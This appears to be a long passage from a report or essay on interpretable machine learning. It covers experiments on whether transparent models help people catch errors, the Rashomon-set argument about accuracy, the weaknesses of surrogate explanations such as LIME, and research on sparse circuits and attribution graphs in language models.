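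The participants also answered multiple-choice questions about where the model went wrong. They picked the right range of values 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The experiment had no group that worked with a hidden model, so we can't tell whether the graphs helped. Someone who knows that few people cycle in a gale could correct the wind error from the predictions alone. The feedback and the warning that the model was flawed may also explain much of the participants' success.

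### Would experts do better?

The participants in these experiments weren't experts in the subjects they were judging. Kruschel and colleagues recruited people whose jobs involve making decisions, but not people who run bicycle schemes. An estate agent might notice at once that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is strange, and so might be less distracted by the coefficients than the participants were. The doctors on the pneumonia project did spot the dangerous asthma rule, but that was a single case, not an experiment.

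*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which experts did tasks from their own work. Some had help from a black-box model alone, and others also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps.

This benefit is much larger than in any of the experiments with lay people, but a heatmap is only a post-hoc explanation. It also directs attention to a particular place in the case, somewhat like the red warning about the apartments, whereas a coefficient doesn't indicate whether a case is unusual. The result shows that experts can benefit from a hint about where to look, but these experiments did not test whether they would benefit as much from seeing a model's full workings.

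Across many experiments, explanations seem to improve people's performance less than the model's advice does. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that people did better with a model that came with explanations, but that the explanations weren't the main reason and their type hardly mattered. Haag (2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, describes earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others reporting negligible or negative effects.

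Most participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that participants got feedback on their performance during the main task in only ten of 74 studies. A loan officer who uses the same points table for years and sees which borrowers default might learn when to distrust it. Motivation could matter too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, regardless of accuracy.

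### Invented tasks and small models

The invented tasks are useful for testing prediction. Participants had no prior knowledge of which medicine suits an alien, so they could answer questions about Lage and colleagues' rules correctly only by using the rules or guessing. But participants also had no way to recognise a bad rule, so the experiments with aliens and unnamed inputs can't show whether people would correct a model.

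Slack and colleagues tested networks with only three hidden neurons, but larger networks would make the same task harder. If people did barely better than chance with three, they won't predict the bank's network, which has 2,000, by looking at its weights. The small size of the models tested is a more serious limitation for models that are supposed to be transparent. Seeing the coefficients helped people predict apartment prices when there were two but not when there were eight, so the benefit may not extend to a longer model, even if every line is readable. None of these experiments tested a points table like SCHUFA's, which has more criteria but needs no multiplication.

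The finding that visible coefficients make people worse at catching mistakes is less certain. It comes from one kind of mistake by one kind of model, and the effect disappeared when people made their own estimates first or got a warning. Bohlen and colleagues found no sign of harm, although most participants in their experiment saw the graphs only before they started. Organisations can't assume that publishing a model's workings will be enough for users to notice its errors, but the evidence doesn't justify hiding the workings to help people catch them.

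The workings can still help someone who has time to study the model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment with three bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. They suggest that a system could warn users about unusual cases, prompt them for their own estimate before displaying a prediction, and hide the coefficients until someone asks for them.

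## Is a transparent model less accurate, and can an explanation replace it?

On tables of noisy data with meaningful columns, such as loan or patient records, a transparent model is often about as accurate as a black box, though the newest neural networks may be starting to do better. On images and text, no model small enough to read is nearly as accurate as a black box. An organisation can keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which is sometimes exact but usually covers much less than a model people can read.

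### The supposed price of transparency

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman stated the common view: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Breiman, who had helped invent the CART method for growing decision trees, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. The researchers on the pneumonia project seemed to face the same choice when they gave up their accurate neural networks for logistic regression.

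Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. An additive model is also simple, but unlike a linear model, it can represent an effect of age that levels off. CART builds trees greedily, choosing one split at a time, so the B that Breiman gave trees for prediction applies to CART and not to the best tree that fits on a page.

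Rudin's earlier paper calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim covers only structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns a person can understand. Rudin writes that when such data is properly prepared, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on any data.

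Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman in a published comment that a long scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and her team's additive model won a prize.

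Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

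A complicated model may also do worse in practice than in tests. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Rudin points to a rival model with three rules about age, sex and past offences that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weak evidence about complexity, though, because Rudin also thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it.

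### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's general argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in some class that satisfies

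error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where the errors are measured on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. Suppose the best model a lender can find is right about 850 of 1,000 past borrowers. With a tolerance of one percentage point, every model that gets at least 840 right is in the set.

The next step assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, as a straight line or gentle curve can follow a slightly wiggly one. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably includes some complex model whose close neighbours are all in the set too. One of those neighbours is simple, so the set contains a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that larger sets contain more simple models, because they have room for more of these neighbourhoods.

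Semenova and colleagues give an artificial example of 100,000 possible models, some of which are chosen at random to count as simple. If 5% of all the models are good, 104 simple ones are enough to give a 99% probability that the best simple model does nearly as well as the best model overall. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 simple ones are needed. Real simple models aren't a random sample, so these figures only illustrate how much the size of the Rashomon set matters.

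Noise in the data tends to make the set larger. Two borrowers with identical files may have different outcomes because one later falls ill, which no model can learn from the files. A complex model can fit such accidents in the training data, but that won't help it with new borrowers, so it loses much of its advantage over a simple one.

Semenova and colleagues also trained decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. In every case, the training error of the best model in these two families fell at first as complexity increased, then stayed roughly constant.

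### When the argument fails

The argument gives no guarantee when few models are good. Rudin expects that mainly in problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. The argument also fails if simple models can't get close to the good complex ones.

Nobody can check in advance whether the argument applies, because the guarantee depends on errors on all possible future cases, not just the training data. As an indirect check, Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing several very different algorithms on the dataset. If they do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The search can still take a computer a very long time.

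The tolerance also matters, because a tolerance of one percentage point allows the simple model to make ten more mistakes per 1,000 borrowers than the best model. Whether that counts as "no trade-off" depends on how serious a mistake is, which the mathematics doesn't measure.

### Recent evidence from tables

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Their results show what people lose by choosing one transparent model over another, but not whether transparent models are less accurate in general, because the comparison didn't include any black boxes.

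On the 137 datasets where the output was a number, such as a price, the methods ranked fairly clearly. The best was an additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models came near the bottom, and did especially badly where the relationships weren't straight lines. When one input was closely related to the output, all the methods did about equally well.

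The other 79 datasets had yes-or-no outputs. The additive model had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' results overlapped too much to rank them. A lender that only needs to accept or refuse people may therefore lose little accuracy by using a short tree. A lender that estimates how much each borrower will repay should probably avoid a plain linear model.

In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) turned five models, including black boxes, into nomograms, which are charts that a doctor can use on paper. The doctor looks up points for each fact about the patient, adds them up and reads off the risk. The models predict death within a year of a heart transplant. The study used records of 50,356 people who received heart transplants in the United States, about 10% of whom died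 within a year.

To make a chart, a program varied one input at a time and recorded how the original model's output changed, averaged over the patients' other data. It did the same for pairs of inputs. With 22 inputs, this gave 22 single effects and 231 paired ones. The program then kept and weighted the effects that best predicted which patients had actually died. The charts left out any effect in the original model that depended on three or more inputs together.

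The researchers trained the models on transplants up to 2016 and tested them on transplants from 2020 to 2022. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A coin flip would score 0.5. To pass, a chart had to keep at least 90% of the original model's advantage over a coin flip, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the original model scored 0.64, the chart had to score at least 0.626.

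| Original model | Effects in the full chart | Full chart passed? | Short chart passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, a published points score | 9 | Yes | No |
| Logistic regression | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest | 22 | Yes | No |
| Gradient tree boosting | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | 30 | Yes | No |

The full charts scored between 0.003 lower and 0.011 higher than the original models. The short charts had only 5 to 11 effects. None of them passed at first, and only two passed after the researchers retrained the shapes of the effects. So the full charts could replace the black boxes, but a chart with 30 effects, ten of them for pairs of inputs, is too complex for a doctor to take in at a glance.

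The black boxes weren't needed. Two kinds of additive model trained from scratch scored 0.647 and 0.645, about the same as the best of the five original models, which scored 0.646. (A third kind, built from small neural networks, scored only 0.615.) But all of these scores are low. Many deaths probably depend on things that aren't in the records, such as details of the surgery, so this is the sort of noisy problem where, by Rudin's argument, a transparent model should be as accurate as a black box. The result doesn't show that a chart would be as accurate on a problem that black boxes solve well.

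Tabular foundation models are newer neural networks that learn from a large number of tables beforehand and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Their results may weaken Rudin's 2025 claim that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares one of them, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, a leading version of gradient tree boosting. TabPFN-3 was better at predicting defaults on 13 of 14 datasets and the size of the loss on six of seven.

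The advantage seems to be moderate. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a TabPFN model averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these networks, puts the typical gain at two to four percentage points of accuracy. For a lender, that would mean 20 to 40 more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants.

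All of these results compare one black box with another. If additive models only match boosted trees, they are now a few points behind the best networks, but someone would have to test this directly. The gap varies a lot between datasets, so a lender can learn its size only by training both kinds of model on its own data. Rudin proposed in 2018 that organisations introducing a black box should have to do this and report how accurate the interpretable models were.

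### Images and text

A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, consists of about 150,000 numbers. A table that gives points for the brightness of each pixel would be useless for recognising birds, because almost every number would change if the bird moved slightly to the left. Rudin accepts that the usual ways of keeping a model short make no sense for pixels.

Instead, Rudin recommends networks that are easier to read. One such network learns typical parts of each kind of bird, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the image are to these examples, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that even for image recognition, the Rashomon set includes interpretable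 models.

This model is less interpretable than a points table. A person can follow the final sum and judge whether two throats look alike, but a deep network calculates the similarities, and nobody can work through that calculation by hand.

Text is harder for the theory to explain. Rudin groups language with images as a problem without noise, but several different words could often come next in a sentence. Even so, small models can't compete with large ones at predicting text. This is probably because the argument's other condition fails, since no short formula or list of rules comes close to any of the good models. Researchers have made parts of language models easier to read, but the models lost some capability.

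### Imitating the whole model

Suppose a lender keeps its neural network and wants to explain it. One option is a surrogate model. The lender takes the files of, say, 10,000 past applicants, runs the network on each and records whether it accepts or refuses. It then trains a small decision tree to reproduce these answers. The training looks for the tree with the smallest value of

share of applicants on whom tree and network disagree + λ × number of end points in the tree

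where λ sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the tree gets an extra end point only if that reduces disagreement by at least one percentage point. Finally, the lender checks how often the two agree on applicants that weren't used to train the tree. This agreement is the surrogate's fidelity. It measures whether the tree matches the network, not whether either is right about who will repay.

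Rudin trains transparent trees directly with nearly the same formula, using the real outcomes instead of the network's answers. Pigot and colleagues also used real outcomes to choose the effects in their charts, so the charts are new models rather than surrogates.

A small decision tree often imitates a neural network badly. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being easy to imitate. They added a training penalty for networks that only a large tree could approximate. They report that the resulting networks were about as accurate as networks trained without the penalty, and noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained on their own. When one small tree wasn't enough, they used a separate tree for each group of cases, such as surgical and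 non-surgical patients in intensive care.

### Imitating the model near one applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, tries to explain one output at a time. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works as follows:

1. Make up many applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's data.
2. Run the network on each of them and record its output.
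3. Give each made-up applicant a weight, which is larger the more they resemble the real one.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted applicants count most.
5. Present the linear model's coefficients as the influence of each input.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g with the smallest value of

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

where f is the network, z is a made-up applicant and w(z) is that applicant's weight. A common choice for the weight is e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the real applicant and σ determines how quickly the weight falls.

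The choice of σ can change the explanation completely. In the earlier loan example, the network with three hidden neurons gave a score of 0.5 to an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.4, and scores above zero mean refusal. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose LIME changes only the debt ratio. The table shows the network's scores and two lines that LIME could fit to them. The narrow line is fitted only to ratios between 0.3 and 0.5, and the wide line is fitted to all five ratios in the table, weighted equally.

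| Debt ratio | Network's score | Narrow line | Wide line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

On the narrow line, each extra 0.1 of debt ratio adds 0.055 to the score, so the applicant would conclude that debt counts against them. On the wide line, the same increase subtracts 0.008, so debt seems almost irrelevant, even slightly helpful. An applicant who trusted the narrow line and paid off all their debt would expect a score of 0.28 but get 0.84.

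*Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, warns that small changes in the scale of the neighbourhood can lead to very different explanations, and that it remains unclear how to choose that scale. It recommends judging how well a surrogate fits by its R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. The wide line's R² is about 3%, which shows that it fits poorly. But the narrow line has a perfect R² on the ratios it was fitted to, so R² would not show that it fails for someone without debt.

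### What 90% agreement leaves out

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation instead. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 90% of applicants doesn't correctly describe the network's decisions for the other 10%, and an applicant usually can't tell which group they are in.

The average rate of agreement also doesn't show where the surrogate's errors are. Suppose the network refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate could accept all 50 of them, refuse 50 people whom the network accepts, and still agree with the network 90% of the time. The 50 applicants the network refused, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation, would all get an explanation of a decision the network didn't make.

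A surrogate can agree perfectly with a model and still use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a model that imitates COMPAS could pick up race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. A surrogate therefore can't establish which inputs a secret model uses, though this doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

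Other explanations leave out too much to be wrong in this way. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the heatmap of evidence for a husky looks almost the same as the heatmap of evidence for a flute. Leblanc describes a similar result for two networks trained on handwritten digits, one with correct labels and the other with random ones. Their heatmaps looked alike, although the second network had learned nothing about digits. Someone who saw only a sensible-looking heatmap could easily trust the wrong network.

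### Explanations that are exact

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt object to treating every post-hoc explanation as an unreliable imitation. They distinguish surrogates, which are separate models and may differ from the original, from explanations that take their information from the original model itself. Explanations of the second kind can be accurate even if a separate program produces them after training.

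One example is to vary a single input for a single person and record the model's output each time. The first two columns of the debt table do this without a fitted line, and every score in them is the network's actual output. Unlike LIME's lines, they show that the score rises again once the applicant has paid off enough debt. If the table included more ratios, the applicant would see that the score never drops below about 0.43, so no change in debt alone would get them the loan.

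A counterfactual can be exact too. If this applicant had two late payments instead of three, the network's score would be −0.24 and the lender would accept. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it again with two late payments. Because the statement covers only one change for one applicant, it can be completely correct without being a replacement for the network. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong therefore applies only to explanations of the whole model or a whole region of it.

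The counterfactual also supports no certain conclusion about the next applicant, and it doesn't show whether the network treats people fairly in general. Rudin adds that a person with information the model lacks, such as a judge who knows the circumstances of a crime, can't work out from a counterfactual how much to adjust the score.

Sokol and Vogt also point out that transparent models may need explaining. For example, people may need a program to pick out the relevant branches of a large decision tree. People misread small models as well. They tend to assume that the first question in a tree is about the most important input, which isn't always true.

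*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. The paper raises this as an objection to post-hoc explanations, but it also applies to transparent models. The lender's tree and logistic regression both refused the same applicant, but they would have accepted that applicant at different debt ratios. Although each ratio was exact for its model, advice based on one model could fail if the lender switched to the other.

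Leblanc concludes that transparent models and post-hoc explanations work best together, since each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A lender using a large decision tree could give a refused applicant the three conditions that settled the decision, and an auditor could check them against the tree. If the lender instead used a neural network and explained its decisions with a surrogate model, the auditor could confirm that the network's output was a refusal, but not that the factors shown by the surrogate had led to it.

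## Can the inner steps of a neural network be made readable?

Researchers have made some inner steps of neural networks readable, but mostly for simple tasks in small networks trained for this purpose. In larger models, they can trace parts of the computation behind some outputs. If these methods worked on the bank's network, an auditor could read the network itself instead of having to trust a surrogate.

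### Why a neuron rarely has a plain meaning

A network would be decomposable if each neuron stood for one thing that people have a word for. But in language models, most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation, called superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

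For example, four neurons form six different pairs, so a network could represent six concepts by switching on a different pair for each. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together mean "French", and neurons 3 and 4 together mean "cooking". Neuron 1 belongs to three pairs, so it switches on for three unrelated concepts, and someone watching only that neuron couldn't tell which one was present. A later layer can distinguish them by responding only when both neurons of a pair are on. But a French recipe would switch on all four neurons, and all six concepts would seem to be present, so the scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

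Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model that could use only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer at a time, which pushed each neuron towards a specific meaning. They then trained ordinary layers to imitate these layers, to measure how much one neuron can combine. Each ordinary neuron combined about 150 of the original neurons.

Neurons may be more useful for tracing a model's steps than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as compactly with its own neurons as with features that a separate program learns. But even a short list of neurons can be hard to read if each neuron has several meanings.

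### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent superposition instead of untangling it afterwards. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but forced most of the weights to be zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

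They looked for circuits, small parts of the network that are enough to carry out one behaviour, as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Python code. After each training step, keep the largest weights and set the others to zero. The share of weights that survives shrinks gradually, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 is left.
2. Pick a simple task in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. The researchers wrote 20 of these.
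3. Search for the smallest part of the model that does the task well. A program decides which nodes to keep, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry values between layers. It freezes every other node at its average value, so that the node carries no information about the text in front of the model.
4. Check that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that the model still does the task with everything else frozen. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
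5. Check that the circuit is necessary by doing the reverse. With only the circuit frozen and the rest of the model intact, the model should do the task badly, and it did.

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. The two predicted Python code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

If a model is made sparser, with more of its weights set to zero but the same total number, its circuits shrink but it predicts text less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and also predicts text better.

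### The circuit that closes a quotation

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it starts with. One of the sparse models produces the correct closing mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections, small enough to draw on a page.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotations. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses attention, the part of a transformer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The first neuron's value determines where attention copies from, and the second neuron's value is what it copies. If the text so far is `print('hello`, attention copies the second neuron's negative value from the opening mark, and the model then predicts a single mark.

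Unlike in the small loan network, every important value here has a name, and a person can follow the calculation from the opening mark to the closing one.

The two neurons and two attention channels may also do other things, since the quotation circuit uses only nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Some nodes in the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training text, but others didn't. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

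### A failure predicted from the mechanism

The second circuit determines how the model closes a Python list. Python puts lists in square brackets, and a nested list contains other lists. At the end of a row, the model has to predict one closing bracket for a flat list or two for a nested one.

The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, instead of counting the brackets. It predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

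| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the mechanism that the model would fail in the last two cases, and it did when they tested both. On long nested lists, the complete model made the same mistake as the isolated circuit, and so did dense models of similar ability.

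The researchers could tell where the model would fail because they knew it was computing an average. Someone who had tested it only on short lists would have had no reason to expect the failure.

Their description of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also play a part, and they removed some redundant components by hand. The correct forecasts suggest that these omissions didn't change the basic mechanism.

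They could only partly explain the circuit for a third task, in which the model had to track whether a variable called `current` held a set or a piece of text. The model seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the program defines the variable, then later use the name to find that place and copy the type back.

### Does the model really use the circuit?

A circuit can pass the test of sufficiency even if the full model does the task differently. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he"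 and "she", took about 10 nodes. A pruning program with enough nodes to choose from seems able to create a behaviour by choosing which ones to switch off.

Drori also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by using only the second name and choosing the pronoun for the other gender. Many circuits apparently did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have used another method.

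These results are a reason to distrust the pruning method but, as Drori notes, not sparse training itself. Drori also set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average values, which may have made the circuits less faithful to the model. Of Gao and colleagues' circuits, the one for brackets has the best support, because it led to a new prediction that held for the complete model.

### Testing one weight at a time

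Circuits cover only behaviours that someone thought to look for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead picked nonzero weights at random from a model and tried to describe when each one matters.

They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule was true and calculated

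recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 90%. The researchers then restored the weight only where the rule was false. If that lowers the loss only to 2.009, the recovery is 10%, so the weight has little effect where the rule is false.

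A weight counted as describable if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. The rule also couldn't be true at more than half of all positions, because a rule that is true almost everywhere would recover nearly everything without explaining anything. Finally, the researchers tested each rule on ten new pieces of text, and the weight had to pass reliably on average.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
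|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training text. Pythia's fall from 12.0% to 0.4% shows how easily a language model can find a rule that fits one text by luck. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

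In the sparse models, the weights that most affected predictions were also the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of them passed. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. Some of its nine incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since the rules described only a word and its close neighbours, not a condition such as "inside an open quotation". The weights that passed aren't fully understood either. The rule about "import" and "from" identifies where a weight matters, but not what it contributes there.

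### Reading models that are already trained

Companies don't build commercial models with mostly zero weights, so researchers also need ways to read dense models. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons in an existing model. The second network has many more units, called features, but its training penalises it for using many at once. This is meant to give each feature one meaning, which researchers guess from the texts that activate it. The largest version, for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

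For a given prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, in which most nodes are features and the lines between them represent contributions. Full graphs can have millions of lines, so the program keeps only the most important ones, and researchers group features with similar meanings.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

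A graph describes the imitation, so the researchers also tested the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" wouldn't have produced California's capital.

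Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successful ones, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the imitation is imperfect. In a test on a smaller language model with 18 layers, the version with features in place of neurons chose the same next token as the original only half the time. To make a graph match the original model on one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features missed but are themselves unexplained. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

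The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another, only what information it moved. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "B", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

People can mislabel features too. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels exactly for two-digit addition because they could run all 10,000 sums. They had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but found that it represents a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts are probably less reliable. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active for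 all of them.

A more basic worry is that the second network may produce the same outputs in a different way from the first. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the type of network that Anthropic used on a toy model whose mechanism was known. The second network could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, which predicted the toy model's behaviour correctly but hid how the model produced it. Experiments like the one with California can catch some of these errors, but researchers have to run a separate one for each claim.

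Korznikov and colleagues could measure how well such methods work because they already knew the units of their sparse model. They compared each real neuron's contribution with the closest learned feature, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler relative of Anthropic's method averaged 0.709, and sparse autoencoders, another popular method, averaged 0.465. Learned features can resemble a model's real parts without matching them closely.

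### Cost and size

Sparse models avoid the problem of imitation because researchers read the model's own weights. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The chips used for AI are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once. When the few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, most of those multiplications are by zero. Better software could reduce this waste, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, or to reach the ability of the best models.

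They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists scalability among the field's open problems. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for patterns from these models in larger ones.

Even with unlimited computing power, the circuits for complicated behaviour could be too large to read. The hospital model was also too large to read, although each of its 4,456 terms was clear. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation in its small sparse models remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues add that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

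Korznikov and colleagues' model is a possible alternative that limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. In a test of its neurons, a language model described each one from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to nearly reproduce the model's prediction, and the median was 12. However, the model has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories, and each circuit explains one prompt instead of a whole task.

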